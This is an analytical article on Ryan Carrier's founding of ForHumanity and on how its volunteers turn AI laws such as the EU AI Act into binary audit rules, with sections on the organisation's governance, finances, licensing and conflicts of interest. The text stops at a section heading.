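# Ryan Carrier's founding of ForHumanity and its volunteer-written AI audit rules

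## Why did Ryan Carrier found ForHumanity, and how did it turn to audit?

ForHumanity is a nonprofit organisation that writes rules for auditing artificial intelligence. Volunteers in many countries draft the rules, which outside auditors can use to check whether a company's AI system meets legal and ethical requirements. Ryan Carrier started the organisation in 2016 after a career in finance and is its executive director. It originally aimed to study and reduce the harms that AI and automation might do, a much broader purpose than auditing. Most information about its early years comes from Carrier and ForHumanity's own publications. Some of these sources are undated, and they are not always consistent.

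### Carrier's career and the events of 2016

Carrier worked in finance for 25 years. According to his biography on ForHumanity's *Board* page, he worked in Standard & Poor's index business and at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. In the late 2000s he was responsible for the Investor Products business of the Australian bank Macquarie. He then owned and ran Nautical Capital, a hedge fund that traded by mathematical models and used AI algorithms to manage its money.

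In *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI that apparently dates from after the 2024 US election, Carrier said that he ran the fund for eight years and "survived" it without getting rich. He stresses this because people who hear "hedge fund" tend to assume he is a wealthy man giving something back.

Carrier was winding up the fund in 2016 when, as he remembers it, several incidents alarmed him. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day it was producing racist messages. He also names Facebook's influence on elections and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook users' data in political campaigns. That affair became a worldwide scandal only in March 2018, so his list probably reflects some hindsight. His two sons were four and six years old, and he tried to picture the world they would grow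 up in if nobody governed the technology.

Carrier was frightened by the distance between the working cultures of finance and technology. People in finance, he said, do everything in the context of risk management, while technology companies had taken "move fast and break things" as their motto. He started a public charity "with no money and no plan", only a mission statement.

### Why look only at the harms?

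The mission statement depends on the finance term "downside risk", which means the possible harm of a thing, considered apart from its expected benefits. An investor studying a fund's downside estimates how much it could lose and how likely that loss is, and calculates the expected gains separately.

Carrier applies the same division to AI because companies that sell it already describe its benefits at length, so a charity doesn't need to. He thinks they have neglected the harms and taken too narrow a view of who bears them. He also argues that reducing harm increases benefit, because removing as much risk as possible from a tool lets people get the most good out of it.

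That argument works only if the controls leave the benefits largely intact. Carrier told Pondering AI that controls might delay a product's release from February to May, though he sees no evidence that regulation stifles innovation. A three-month delay is worth accepting to fix a hiring tool that would otherwise discriminate. It might not be worth accepting for some other system, and an examiner who looks only at harms can't tell the two cases apart.

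This limitation would be serious for a legislature but is less so for ForHumanity, which does not try to decide which systems should exist. "We don't recommend prohibitions of any kind," Carrier said in Busted Cubicle's *Call to Action*, an undated article from 2023 or later. He explained that ForHumanity accepts technology where it is, even though it considers some systems very risky, and then looks for ways to make them less risky. ForHumanity builds its rules from legislation, so they have to follow the law where it forbids a practice, but the organization does not campaign for bans of its own.

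### Legal form

The organisation's legal name is ForHumanity Inc. Its 2024 US tax return, reproduced on the nonprofit-data site Siviq, lists it as a corporation with an address in Thornwood, New York, and Carrier as its president. The return does not give the date or state of incorporation. The state may not be New York, because a US corporation can have its office in one state and its charter from another.

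ForHumanity is a 501(c)(3) organisation, a US charity that is exempt from federal income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. It already described itself this way in February 2021, but two directories of US charities, PlainCharity's *ForHumanity Inc* and Gudsy's *Forhumanity Inc*, date the tax authority's ruling to April 2025 without explaining the gap. The earlier description may still have been correct, since an organisation can receive a new ruling when it regains a lapsed status.

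ForHumanity Europe is a separate body. It is an association under the French law of 1901, the usual form for nonprofits in France, according to ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance*, a page on one of its certification schemes. Carrier is president of both bodies. ForHumanity Europe is the younger of the two and existed by about 2024, when Carrier said in the AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity* that the charity was established on both continents.

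### The turn to audit

Accounts differ on when audit entered the plan. ForHumanity's page on its audit programme, *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, gives a start date of 2016. According to Carrier's biography in MIT Sloan Management Review, he launched the nonprofit with the goal of auditing corporate AI. Neither account fits well with Carrier having a mission statement but no plan when he founded ForHumanity.

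The biography on the board page suggests instead that Carrier founded ForHumanity because of the risks and later focused on audit as "one means" of reducing them. This order is more believable because it agrees with Carrier's own recollection, and because an organisation may easily come to say that its main programme began when it was founded.

By 12 February 2019, Carrier had made audit central to his plan, which he set out in full that day in *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (Carrier, 2019), a post on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. He wrote that there were already plenty of ethical guidelines for AI. The engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute and Google had written some, and the European Union had set up a working group to do the same. He thought accountability was missing, and he proposed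 to provide it by giving audit firms rules to check companies against.

The rules were to cover five areas, which remain ForHumanity's categories: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. In an interview in about 2020 with Luca Flurin Brunner, managing director of the Swiss foundation CognitiveValley, Carrier admitted that the categories overlap. He meant to let the volunteers draw the boundaries, but he outlined each category. Trust is the loosest, covering accessibility, explainability, control and safety. Ethics concerns the decisions of the people who design and build a system. Under bias, an auditor would look for procedures that help avoid it, and under privacy, for respect for each citizen's legal rights. Cybersecurity protects the other four from outside attack.

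Every rule also had to be binary, meaning that a company either complies with it or does not. Carrier expected many grey areas. The volunteers would try to break each one into yes-or-no questions, or else require the company to disclose what it was doing, since an auditor can at least check whether a disclosure exists. They would leave anything they could not handle in either way out of the audit.

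A company that passed could license a seal called SAFEAI and print it on its packaging. One that failed would get some time to fix the problems before its failure became public. Carrier hoped this would make responsible AI profitable and dangerous AI costly. The scheme relied on consumers and competitors for much of its enforcement, perhaps because Carrier had spent his life in markets.

The 2019 post described a plan for an organisation that barely existed. It promised dedicated staff for each of the five areas, with office hours to suit every time zone. Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network that ForHumanity consisted of one person in March 2020. He was presumably counting only people who did the daily work, since Steve Banowit had joined the board in 2017. Drafting seems to have begun in earnest in 2020. ForHumanity dates its continuous work on data-protection schemes from August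 of that year, and by February 2021 it reported more than 220 contributors.

Traces of the broader purpose remained in this period. The introduction to Brunner's interview still describes ForHumanity as a body that examines "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and develops public policy programmes as well as solutions for companies. Carrier's answers are all about audit, so the introduction reads like an outdated description.

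The demand for binary rules helps to explain why broader harms, such as lower wages and threats to human survival, dropped out. An auditor can establish whether a company obtained consent for the data it holds, but can't attest, with a yes or a no, that the company's product won't combine with other companies' products to cause those broader harms. Once ForHumanity had chosen audit, it could deal directly only with harms that appear inside a single organisation and leave evidence there.

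### What Carrier means by an independent audit

Carrier uses the word "audit" in a strict sense. In *How Do We Audit AI?*, an episode of his podcast on AI ethics, Reid Blackman recalls that Carrier once told him to stop calling his own services audits. Blackman asked how an audit differed from an assessment, and Carrier persuaded him.

In their February 2021 paper *Taxonomy*, Carrier and Shea Brown, an astrophysicist who heads the AI consultancy BABL AI, complained that people in AI ethics were calling any close look at an algorithm an audit. They define an independent audit as one in which a certified outsider checks a system against published rules that neither the auditor nor the audited company wrote. Only the company pays for the audit, but the auditor works on behalf of the public, reports to the public and is liable if the report is false.

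An assessor or consultant has to satisfy only the client. They can suggest improvements, train staff and tailor their advice. Their findings stay private, and they face no liability comparable to an auditor's if those findings are wrong. For example, if a rule requires all employees to take a training course, an auditor checks only whether they all took it, while a consultant might spend weeks on whether they take it in a classroom or online.

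Assurance lies between the two and is a wider term that includes audit. Carrier and Brown use it for checks that have the same independence and liability as an audit but may rest on softer standards, such as the trustworthy AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

ForHumanity defines an independent auditor as one that takes no money from the client except the audit fee. Its licences also forbid a firm to audit a company and advise it within the same twelve months. Carrier made clear in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (May 2021) that a firm may still do both for different clients.

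Part of the reasoning behind this is that a firm has a conflict of interest when it audits its own advice. Carrier also told Pondering AI that most people intend to do the right thing until they get busy or the boss wants the work by next week. In his view, knowing that an outsider will check their work changes how they behave before anyone is harmed, whereas a regulator's fine comes afterwards.

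Carrier and Brown concluded that most of the services then on offer, whatever their label, were assessments or consulting at best. The distinction matters because readers of an "audit report" have good reason to want to know who paid for it and who wrote the rules. It also serves ForHumanity's interests, since a strict audit needs third-party rules and certified practitioners, and ForHumanity supplies both. Others backed the idea too. In the same year, Carrier and nineteen co-authors published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that discussed independent audits as a way of governing AI safety (Winfield, Yeong and colleagues, 2021).

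### A mission wider than its method

Carrier says the mission statement has stayed the same since 2016, which is nearly true in substance, but there are at least two wordings. The older one, which is still on the board page and which Carrier quoted in his May 2021 guide, concerns the downside risks of "the ubiquitous advance of AI & Automation" and includes a promise to "ensure the optimal outcome". The version on the tax return for 2024 refers instead to "AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems". Its full text, on the page for the ForHumanity governance scheme, commits the organisation to reducing risk "where possible", so as to maximise the benefits of these systems.

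ForHumanity had already used the qualification "where possible" in a fundraising appeal of about 2020. The loss of the word "automation" is more interesting, because automation means machines taking over people's work across an economy, while an autonomous system is a product with an owner who can hire an auditor. The change may have been only tidying up, but it brought the statement closer to the audit work ForHumanity had learned to do. Even so, ForHumanity's methods narrowed much more than its stated mission, which would still cover research on unemployment or human extinction.

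Carrier still worries about automation. He told Busted Cubicle that the more tasks a company automates, the more of its earnings go to the holders of capital. He said he could start a company today, hire nobody and put all the money into machines, which he called "a problem". He did not offer audit as the remedy. He thought the change was coming regardless, and that the question was how to handle it. Nothing in his account of the five areas would stop such a company. It would need a few people for the ethics committee and the other oversight bodies that ForHumanity's rules require, but with them it could in principle pass an audit.

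## How do volunteers turn laws into audit rules?

### The procedure Carrier designed

Carrier planned the rule-writing process before he had anyone to carry it out. In his 2019 post and his interview with Brunner about a year later, he said each of the five risk areas would have a full-time, paid curator who would hold office hours for two hours every day. A permanent online chat would let people who had missed a session catch up. The curators would also have to seek out experts, and ForHumanity would judge the curators partly on the diversity of the views they brought in.

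A rule would begin as an open discussion of a broad topic. Anyone could turn the discussion into a draft rule, provided it met ForHumanity's tests. The curator would then return the draft to the community, whose members would debate its definitions and test it on case studies before consenting or dissenting. Once the curator felt that they had reached consensus, the rule would go to the board with the arguments for it and a record of the dissent. The board would vote on new rules every quarter. After the vote, the curator would have to keep working on the remaining objections by adjusting the rule or proposing new rules, and the cycle would start again.

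Carrier promised in 2019 that everyone's vote would count equally, whether or not they were technical experts. But the curator would decide when the community had reached consensus, and the board would have the final say. The board could use the record of dissent to check the curator, because it could see which objections the curator had failed to resolve.

### How the volunteers work

There is no sign that ForHumanity ever hired the curators. Carrier called the organisation "unfunded" in September 2021, in the covering letter to the US standards agency NIST for *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021). ForHumanity also describes itself as "all-volunteer" on its registration page, *Get Involved*.

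Anyone who fills in the form there becomes a Contributor and receives an invitation to ForHumanity's workspace on Slack, a group-chat service. Contributors also get access to a shared spreadsheet of audit rules. They can comment word by word on the rules, definitions and explanatory notes, and suggest new rules. The comments are public, and ForHumanity encourages people to seek support for the changes they want. A newcomer can help by improving just one definition or word choice.

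Most projects have their own Slack channel. On an undated onboarding page, ForHumanity lists channels for biometrics, hiring, US state privacy laws and accessibility, and gives version numbers for some drafts. Its *Projects* page lists later groups, including one on hiring tools that has met weekly since February 2023 and one on language models and "digital workers" that started in January 2024. Fellows, the most committed volunteers, guide the projects and are responsible for keeping the criteria up to date.

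The weekly meetings have roughly replaced the curators' daily office hours, but the formal decisions have no clear replacement. ForHumanity promises to consider all suggestions and make changes "on an as-needed basis", but does not say who decides what is needed. Its later accounts of the drafting do not mention a quarterly vote on each rule or a record of dissent for the board. A volunteer who disagrees can still leave a public comment, but nobody seems to have the curator's duty to collect objections and try to resolve them.

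### Voting and locking

New Contributors were also supposed to receive an invitation to Loomio, an online tool for group decisions, where they could vote on "audits with formal change criteria". The phrase implies that only some sets of rules went to a vote, perhaps those too far advanced for people to simply edit. ForHumanity had a Loomio group by about mid-2021, judging by the 390 contributors it reported there. The group's public page describes the audit programme but gives no vote results.

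ForHumanity may no longer use Loomio. Its onboarding page, which seems to date from 2022 or 2023, sends newcomers to Slack and doesn't mention voting. The registration page still mentions voting, but nobody appears to have revised that page for years, since it has Latin filler text in place of testimonials.

Volunteers can change a set of rules until ForHumanity "locks" it. This step is necessary because a company can't prepare for an audit if the rules may change the week before, and a regulator can't approve a text that people are still editing. Carrier and colleagues told NIST that contributors revise the criteria "over and over again" until ForHumanity submits them to governments and regulators, so many sets are probably locked at submission. Work then continues on the next version. The onboarding page lists version 1.2 of the rules for the UK's Children's Code, which covers online services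 that children use, and shows version 1.3 in progress.

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) sets out rules for changing finished criteria. If a regulator has approved the criteria, only the regulator can authorise a change. Otherwise, ForHumanity announces when the new version takes effect, and a certified company has until its next annual audit to comply. An auditor or audited company that finds a criterion unworkable can appeal to the Executive Director, and a successful appeal lasts a year.

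### The tests a rule must pass

Carrier told Brunner that a rule has to be measurable, implementable, binary and unambiguous, and that the community must be able to keep revising it. A rule is measurable if an auditor can compare it with evidence. It is implementable if a company can follow it, which is why ForHumanity invites industry to comment on drafts. To reduce ambiguity, the drafters define their main terms and print them in bold with capital letters, as lawyers do in contracts.

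These tests matter because the auditor is liable for a false certificate and cannot certify a company as partly compliant. Suppose a rule required a company to treat job applicants fairly. An auditor could not know whether a court would later agree that the company had done so, and would be safest refusing the certificate. ForHumanity also argues that when a criterion is ambiguous, auditors protect themselves by presuming that the company does not comply.

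ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) is a set of criteria for organisations that buy AI, algorithmic and autonomous (AAA) systems. It has a more workable definition of "adverse impact", which is a selection rate below a fairness threshold (for instance, 80%) set by the organisation's Ethics Committee. An auditor can check the rate against the threshold, but the committee has to make the difficult decision about how much inequality to tolerate.

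Each rule has a binary result, but the auditor also uses some judgement in reaching it. Even a strict requirement calls for "sufficient" compliance. ForHumanity publishes templates and guidance to help, but leaves the certifying firm to decide what is sufficient, so two competent auditors could still disagree about the same file.

### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

Every rule in the 2023 manual takes one of three forms, and all three require documents.

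| Word | Meaning | Evidence that satisfies the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| SHALL | A requirement. The law or a regulator demands it, or people need the protection, and compliance is feasible. | Proof that the company meets the requirement |
| SHOULD | A recommendation. Ignoring it probably creates a risk. | Proof that the company follows it, or a written explanation of why it accepted the risk |
| MAY | A choice, with no preferred option. | A record of the choice and its pros and cons |

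A company can therefore disregard a SHOULD and still pass if it has written down its reasons. This makes the recommendation binary, because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company chose well. A MAY is even easier to satisfy, although the choice can bring further requirements. In the 2026 procurement guidance, ForHumanity explains only SHALL and SHOULD, and says the auditor evaluates a SHOULD "in context", which sounds looser than the 2023 version.

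Each criterion also names a type of evidence, such as a contract, correspondence, an internal log, a procedure manual or a public document. For some criteria, the auditor tests the system or watches it at work. ForHumanity's examples are having a company restore its data from a backup and inspecting network traffic to see whether it is encrypted. Auditors may switch to a method that gives more assurance, but never to one that gives less. A high-level policy is not enough, because it doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

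### Reading the EU AI Act

ForHumanity's longest documented reading exercise covers the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which bans some uses of AI and regulates others it classes as high-risk. Members began reading the text for two hours a week on 28 April 2021, a week after the European Commission published its proposal, and later began to draft criteria. By about 2024 they were meeting for three hours a week and, as Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network, still going through it "word by word, line by line, definition by definition". Even at two hours a week, they would have spent more than 300 hours on it by June 2024, when the EU adopted the final text.

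ForHumanity's volunteers drafted audit rules for the EU AI Act while the law was still changing. According to the group's *EU AI Act* page, it analysed every version. It has produced one certification scheme for providers, which develop AI systems, and another for deployers, which use them. Both build on a general governance scheme called CORE, which ForHumanity treats as the prerequisite for all its other schemes.

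The Act's requirements also depend on what a system is for. It classes most AI used in recruitment as high-risk, so the hiring group has identified and defined 62 uses of such tools. That work led to ForHumanity's *EU Automated Employment Decision Tool Use Case List 2026* (2026). Chris Leong and Esther Y. Chung report that a later political agreement, reached in May 2026, postpones the deadline to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Their guide, Leong and Chung (2026), *Necessity Assessment Body of Knowledge & Template*, explains how a company can justify using an AI system at all.

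An audit criterion can be a paraphrase of the law, the volunteers' interpretation of it or their addition to it. Carrier said that the scheme follows the intent of the Act "at least as far as we interpret it", and that the group writes its own best practice where it finds no obvious legal answer. The catalogue of criteria in the procurement guidance has columns for the subject, text and evidence but not for the legal source, so readers have to work out which kind each criterion is.

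### From an article to the evidence

For example, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. ForHumanity has published a criterion on the same subject.

ForHumanity's criterion, under "Prohibited Systems" in the procurement guidance, requires the buyer's Ethics Committee to consult legal experts and check the planned purchase for four kinds of technique, including detecting people's emotional state. The committee must record any prohibition in its Ethical Risk Assessment, tell the business team to change the proposal and add the constraint to the specification for the purchase. The criterion lists procedure manuals and correspondence as the evidence.

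For example, a call centre might want to buy software that detects frustration in its employees' voices. An auditor would ask for the committee's assessment of the proposal, its correspondence with the lawyers, the entry in the risk assessment, the message to the business team and the revised specification. The call centre would fail the audit if the committee had never looked at the proposal, or had found the problem and told nobody.

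ForHumanity's wording differs from the Act's, however. The criterion applies to emotion detection "without a validation and appeals process", and it extends beyond work and education to any use that compromises people's rights. The call centre could read this as permission to use the software if employees can appeal against its conclusions, an exception the Act does not make.

Other parts of the guidance close this gap. ForHumanity excludes emotion recognition systems that the Act prohibits, and a separate criterion requires the buyer to list every legal prohibition as a design constraint. The looser wording may be deliberate, since ForHumanity meant the guidance for worldwide use, including in countries without a ban. But someone who read only the loosely worded criterion could get the law wrong, and rules that have to be unambiguous shouldn't allow that.

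The list also includes the use of a system without a validated "causal hypothesis" and "construct validity", which none of the Act's bans covers. The buyer needs evidence that the system measures what it is supposed to measure, and that a real cause lies behind the relationship it relies on. This is a sensible requirement for a tool said to read character from a face. But ForHumanity created this prohibition itself, even though Carrier has said the organisation doesn't recommend any.

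### How many rules are there?

ForHumanity reported over 3,000 "lines of audit" in a fundraising appeal from about 2020. In September 2021, Carrier and colleagues described "thousands" of binary statements. In about 2024, Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network that the volunteers had drafted more than 7,000 "risk controls, treatments and mitigations".

The total has clearly grown, but a line of audit may not be the same as a control. The schemes also overlap. The projects page lists eleven for privacy alone, including separate ones for the EU and the UK, whose privacy laws are still very similar. If the 7,000 includes every scheme, the number of distinct requirements is probably much smaller.

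### Judgement or paperwork?

One objection to binary rules is that they turn ethical judgement into paperwork. In the call-centre example, the auditor can establish that the committee considered the software, but does not have to assess the committee's reasoning. The same problem arises with automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 14 of the Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of this tendency. ForHumanity turned this duty into training, with a record of who completed it, as part of an awareness curriculum that takes two or three hours a year. An auditor can check the record, but it doesn't show whether the trainees overrule the machine when it is wrong.

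Carrier's reply is that when an auditor can't judge something, the company can disclose it. He wrote in 2019 that with disclosure "at least the public can choose which shade of gray they prefer". For example, ForHumanity lets a small company that can't support an Ethics Committee give the committee's duties to a single officer, but the certification report must note that this increases the risk. With that disclosure, the drafters don't have to decide how small a company must be to deserve the exemption.

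This works for people who can see the disclosure and act on it. A customer can buy from someone else, but a job applicant usually can't choose which software an employer uses to screen applications. Much of the evidence is also internal. In the call-centre example, the auditor would read the committee's correspondence, which the employees would probably never see.

ForHumanity has a better defence in the quality of the documents it demands. When a company makes a difficult decision, the 2023 manual requires minutes of the debate, evidence that the company weighed the trade-offs and a statement of the risk it accepted. Leong and Chung's guide is stricter. It requires the company to show that no less intrusive method would work comparably well, and to record the alternatives it rejected. Convenience and lower cost do not justify a more complex system. A cynical company could invent all this,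 but a regulator might later use the written record against it. A company that is merely busy may consider these questions only because it has to write the documents.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards can encourage good practice but can't certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to determine them. They were writing about the standards that support the AI Act, but the argument applies equally to ForHumanity's criteria. ForHumanity offers its scheme as a way to "confirm conformity with the act", which is reasonable because the Act itself relies on conformity assessments. However, a system could pass an assessment and still violate someone's rights, and that person would then have to go to court.

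## Who controls ForHumanity, and who pays for it?

### Contributors, Fellows and directors

Contributors can comment on ForHumanity's draft rules, but the Fellows have more power because, according to ForHumanity, they "regularly elect, from within their ranks, the majority of directors for the Board". Sundar Narayanan, an ethics and compliance adviser, seems to have joined the board this way. He was a Fellow in September 2021, when he helped write the submission to NIST, and is listed as a director on the board page.

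ForHumanity describes the Fellows as people with an "extraordinary commitment" to its mission, but doesn't say who judges that commitment. Whoever appoints the Fellows also decides who can vote and stand for the board, so if the directors appoint them, they choose their own voters. A charity's bylaws normally cover such appointments. US charities don't have to put their bylaws online, but they must show their application for tax exemption to anyone who asks, and applicants often attach the bylaws.

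ForHumanity's written policy still gives the board the final say on every rule, as Carrier planned in 2019. Its *Authored work acceptable use standards*, an undated set of conditions for using its name and logo, describes the board as "the voting body" for the audit standards, with votes every quarter.

The board can hardly read every rule, however. ForHumanity has thousands of criteria, and the four directors other than Carrier each worked about four hours a week, without pay, according to the 2024 tax return that Siviq reproduces. These directors must therefore depend on Carrier and the Fellows to tell them which criteria need attention.

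Carrier probably holds much of the practical power at ForHumanity. He runs it from day to day as Executive Director and also chairs the board that should supervise him. Founders of small charities often hold both posts, and the other directors can outvote him. But he worked 60 hours a week, fifteen times as many as any of them, and he hears appeals from auditors who find a criterion unworkable.

A regulator's control over the schemes it has approved is one outside check. In the system ForHumanity described in 2023, a national accreditation body would also regularly review ForHumanity itself, as the supplier of the rules.

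### Exclusion and appeal

ForHumanity has published two undated versions of its code of conduct. They list the same offences, including slurs, offensive language and mockery of other participants, but they differ on who can exclude a person.

The version on ForHumanity's audit programme page gives the Executive Director "sole discretion" over exclusion. Appeals go to "the Executive Director and/or Board of Directors", so a volunteer might have to appeal to the man who excluded them. Offenders get one warning before they lose their account.

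ForHumanity's *Code of Conduct*, a separate page, lets either the Executive Director or the board exclude someone, and the appeal goes to whichever did not make the decision. This is fairer, but Carrier chairs the board, so he would preside over an appeal against his own decision unless he stepped aside. A later passage also has the Executive Director deciding "in consultation with the Board of Directors", so the board would be reviewing a decision it had helped to make. The code also allows immediate exclusion for serious breaches.

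Some of the offences are vague. Contributors can break the code by delivering promised work late, or by "failure to yield", which seems to mean taking up room that other people want. A stubborn critic of a draft might be accused of that. Neither version of the code makes disagreement an offence, and any volunteer group needs a way to remove people who ruin its meetings. But ForHumanity could define these offences more clearly, since it already writes unambiguous rules for companies.

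### Who owns the rules?

Under both versions of the code, Contributors and Fellows donate their time, work and comments unless they have a contract that provides otherwise. ForHumanity Inc. owns the resulting rules and publishes them under a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and share them with credit, but not use them commercially or distribute altered versions.

Anyone who wants to earn money with the rules needs a separate licence. ForHumanity offers four kinds: for auditors and consultants, for software companies, for commercial teachers and for universities. It does not negotiate the terms. Firms that issue certificates or sell services based on the rules must also employ ForHumanity-certified auditors.

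Volunteers also need a licence to use the rules in paid work. A consultant who spent a year helping to write the rules on hiring tools would still need one to apply them for an employer.

ForHumanity describes Carrier's method on its board page as an "open-source, crowd-sourced process". The process is open in that anyone can join it, but programmers use "open source" for software that anyone may use, change and redistribute, including for profit. ForHumanity's rules don't meet that definition because their licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions.

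A reason for these restrictions is that a company might otherwise delete an inconvenient criterion and still claim to have passed a ForHumanity audit. But ForHumanity already controls its name and logo, and could use that control to prevent such claims without restricting edits.

The restrictions also prevent volunteers who fall out with ForHumanity from taking the rules with them. In open-source projects, programmers who lose confidence in the leaders can copy the code and carry on without them, which protects volunteers by giving the leaders a reason to listen.

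### How many people take part?

ForHumanity's membership figures have risen quickly but are rough. *Comments of ForHumanity* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021), sent to NIST, gives three different totals: over 400 contributors in the introduction, more than 500 experts and practitioners in Carrier's covering letter, and more than 450 people from 46 countries a page later.

| Date | People reported | Where |
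|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1 | Carrier's interview with the AI Data & Analytics Network |
| About 2020 | Over 100 contributors and 23 Fellows | ForHumanity's fundraising appeal |
| About mid-2021 | Over 390 | ForHumanity's Loomio page |
| September 2021 | Over 400, 450 or 500 | Carrier and colleagues |
| August 2023 | Over 1,500 | ForHumanity's audit manual |
| About 2024 | Over 2,200, from 98 countries | Carrier's interview with the AI Data & Analytics Network |
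| After November 2024 | 2,500, from 98 countries | Carrier on Pondering AI |
| July 2026 | Over 3,200 | ForHumanity's procurement guidance |

ForHumanity tells people they may register "just to explore" and adds everyone who registers to its Contributor page, so the page may include people who haven't drafted any rules. Unless ForHumanity removes inactive people, the number of listed contributors will keep rising even if most of them never come back.

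The number of people who wrote or commented on a criterion in a given year would be more useful than any of the totals in the table. ForHumanity could probably work it out, since comments on the rules are public.

Many people may come to ForHumanity for its training. Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network that more than 1,600 people had joined its education centre, when the organisation had about 2,200 members. He did not say how many people belonged to both groups.

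### Income and pay

In 2019 Carrier expected to run ForHumanity on donations and on licences for the SAFEAI seal. The donations came slowly. In about 2020, ForHumanity asked for $10,000 on the fundraising site GoFundMe and received $1,651, from 25 donations. The tax return on Siviq gives the charity's income for five years:

| Year | Gifts | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,300 | none listed | $1,300 |
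| 2021 | $13,450 | $17,000 | $30,450 |
| 2022 | $13,002 | $23,041 | $36,043 |
| 2023 | $70,000 | $25,124 | $95,124 |
| 2024 | $12,000 | $17,137 | $29,137 |

Carrier exaggerated only slightly when he called ForHumanity "unfunded" in September 2021. Gifts from 2023 make up more than a third of the five-year total. Outsiders can't tell from the return who gave the money, because the tax authority doesn't disclose the names of a charity's large donors.

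The services are presumably licences and training, but the return does not list them separately. Carrier said in about 2024 that "numerous groups" licensed ForHumanity's work. ForHumanity charges licensees only once they earn revenue from it, so the small sums suggest that few of them earned much, though low fees might also explain the sums.

In 2024 ForHumanity spent $34,232 more than it received, and it ended the year with $2,718. Its largest expense was the $40,000 it paid Carrier, which was more than its income for the year. If he worked 60 hours a week, that was less than $13 an hour. Because of this payment, ForHumanity was not entirely "all-volunteer" in 2024, although its registration page describes it that way.

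These figures cover only the US charity. Any income of ForHumanity Europe would be separate, and the US return lists no controlled entity.

Carrier and colleagues told NIST that standards bodies rely largely on industry funding and that ForHumanity wanted to provide some balance. ForHumanity has avoided depending on large industry grants, unless the $70,000 came from a company. But it has hardly any money, and depends instead on Carrier's willingness to work long hours for low pay.

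### The seal and the credit agencies

In his 2019 post, Carrier criticised credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower pays for the rating, so an agency that is too strict may lose business. He wrote that ForHumanity would be different because it "does not exist to profit from audit compliance". But companies would buy the SAFEAI licence only after passing an audit, so ForHumanity would earn more if more companies passed.

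But the incentive is weaker than a credit agency's, because an agency judges its own customer, while under Carrier's plan an outside auditor would judge the company by rules that apply to everyone. ForHumanity could not pass one company in return for a fee. It could only make the rules easier for all companies, in public, and a seal that any company could get would soon be worth little. As a charity, it also has no shareholders who could profit from the fees.

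The conflict of interest that Carrier saw in credit ratings is more likely to affect the auditors, because a company chooses and pays its auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Carrier relies mainly on the auditor's liability and the binary rules to prevent lenient audits. ForHumanity also forbids auditors and consultants to refer clients to each other too often, in case they become too comfortable with each other's work. It requires auditors to allow inspections of their reports and working papers.

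ForHumanity has since replaced the SAFEAI seal with its IAAIS logo, and its licences now also cover auditors, consultants and software companies. This gives it a different incentive, because it earns more when these firms do more business. It could gain from longer, more complicated rules that companies need help to follow. It would also gain from compulsory audits, which it advocates. Its income of $17,137 from services is too small to explain much of its behaviour so far, but these incentives would become important if a government made the audits compulsory.

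### Directors and volunteers with businesses of their own

Several of the directors on ForHumanity's board page have a commercial interest in AI ethics or auditing. Shea Brown, Carrier's co-author, heads BABL AI. Cari Miller advises companies on ethical AI governance. Jo Stansfield's firm helps technology businesses with diversity and inclusion, particularly where AI is involved. Enrico Panai, an AI ethicist, consults for large corporations. Miller and Stansfield are also ForHumanity Certified Auditors.

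The page may be out of date. It lists seven directors, but only three of them, Carrier, Panai and Steve Banowit, are on the 2024 tax return. The other two directors on the return are Adam Leon Smith and Jacqueline Hughes.

Directors who advise companies for a living know how their clients build and buy AI, and a board without them would probably write worse rules. But they also vote on rules that can create work for their own firms. For example, a director who sells training for ethics committees might sincerely believe that every company needs a trained committee.

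ForHumanity describes itself as independent of auditors and consultants. In its acceptable use standards, it forbids directors to use their position to endorse products or services. They may still mention that they sit on the board and that the board sets the audit standards, which could impress a client as much as an endorsement would.

A rule that directors must declare an interest and abstain from the vote would deal with the more serious problem. The 2024 return doesn't show whether ForHumanity has such a rule, because it is on a short form for small charities that has no question about conflict-of-interest policies.

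Siviq's copy of the return shows no income for 2020 to 2024 from "disqualified persons", a tax term for insiders that includes directors and companies they control. If the entry is correct, no company controlled by a serving director paid ForHumanity for a licence in those years.

In 2019, Carrier held up the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, as a model. The board employs its members full time and makes them cut ties with their previous firms, which ForHumanity could not afford to do.

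Ordinary volunteers can benefit as well. They learn the rules early, meet possible clients and employers, and can train to become certified auditors. ForHumanity teaches the courses online. Candidates must score at least 70% on the quizzes before taking a supervised, closed-book exam, and they pay a fee for certification.

The same person may therefore donate work to the rules, pay ForHumanity for a credential in them and then need a licence to use them in business. A recognised credential might still earn back its cost many times over. But it is valuable only if companies want ForHumanity audits, so volunteers who hold one have a financial reason to favour compulsory audits.

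## Do Carrier's arguments for crowdsourced rules hold up?

Carrier gives four main reasons for having volunteers write audit rules in the open. He thinks that a large and varied group knows more than a committee, that it is more independent of industry than a standards body, that open rules are easier to obey, and that accountants have already shown how private rules become law.

### What a crowd knows

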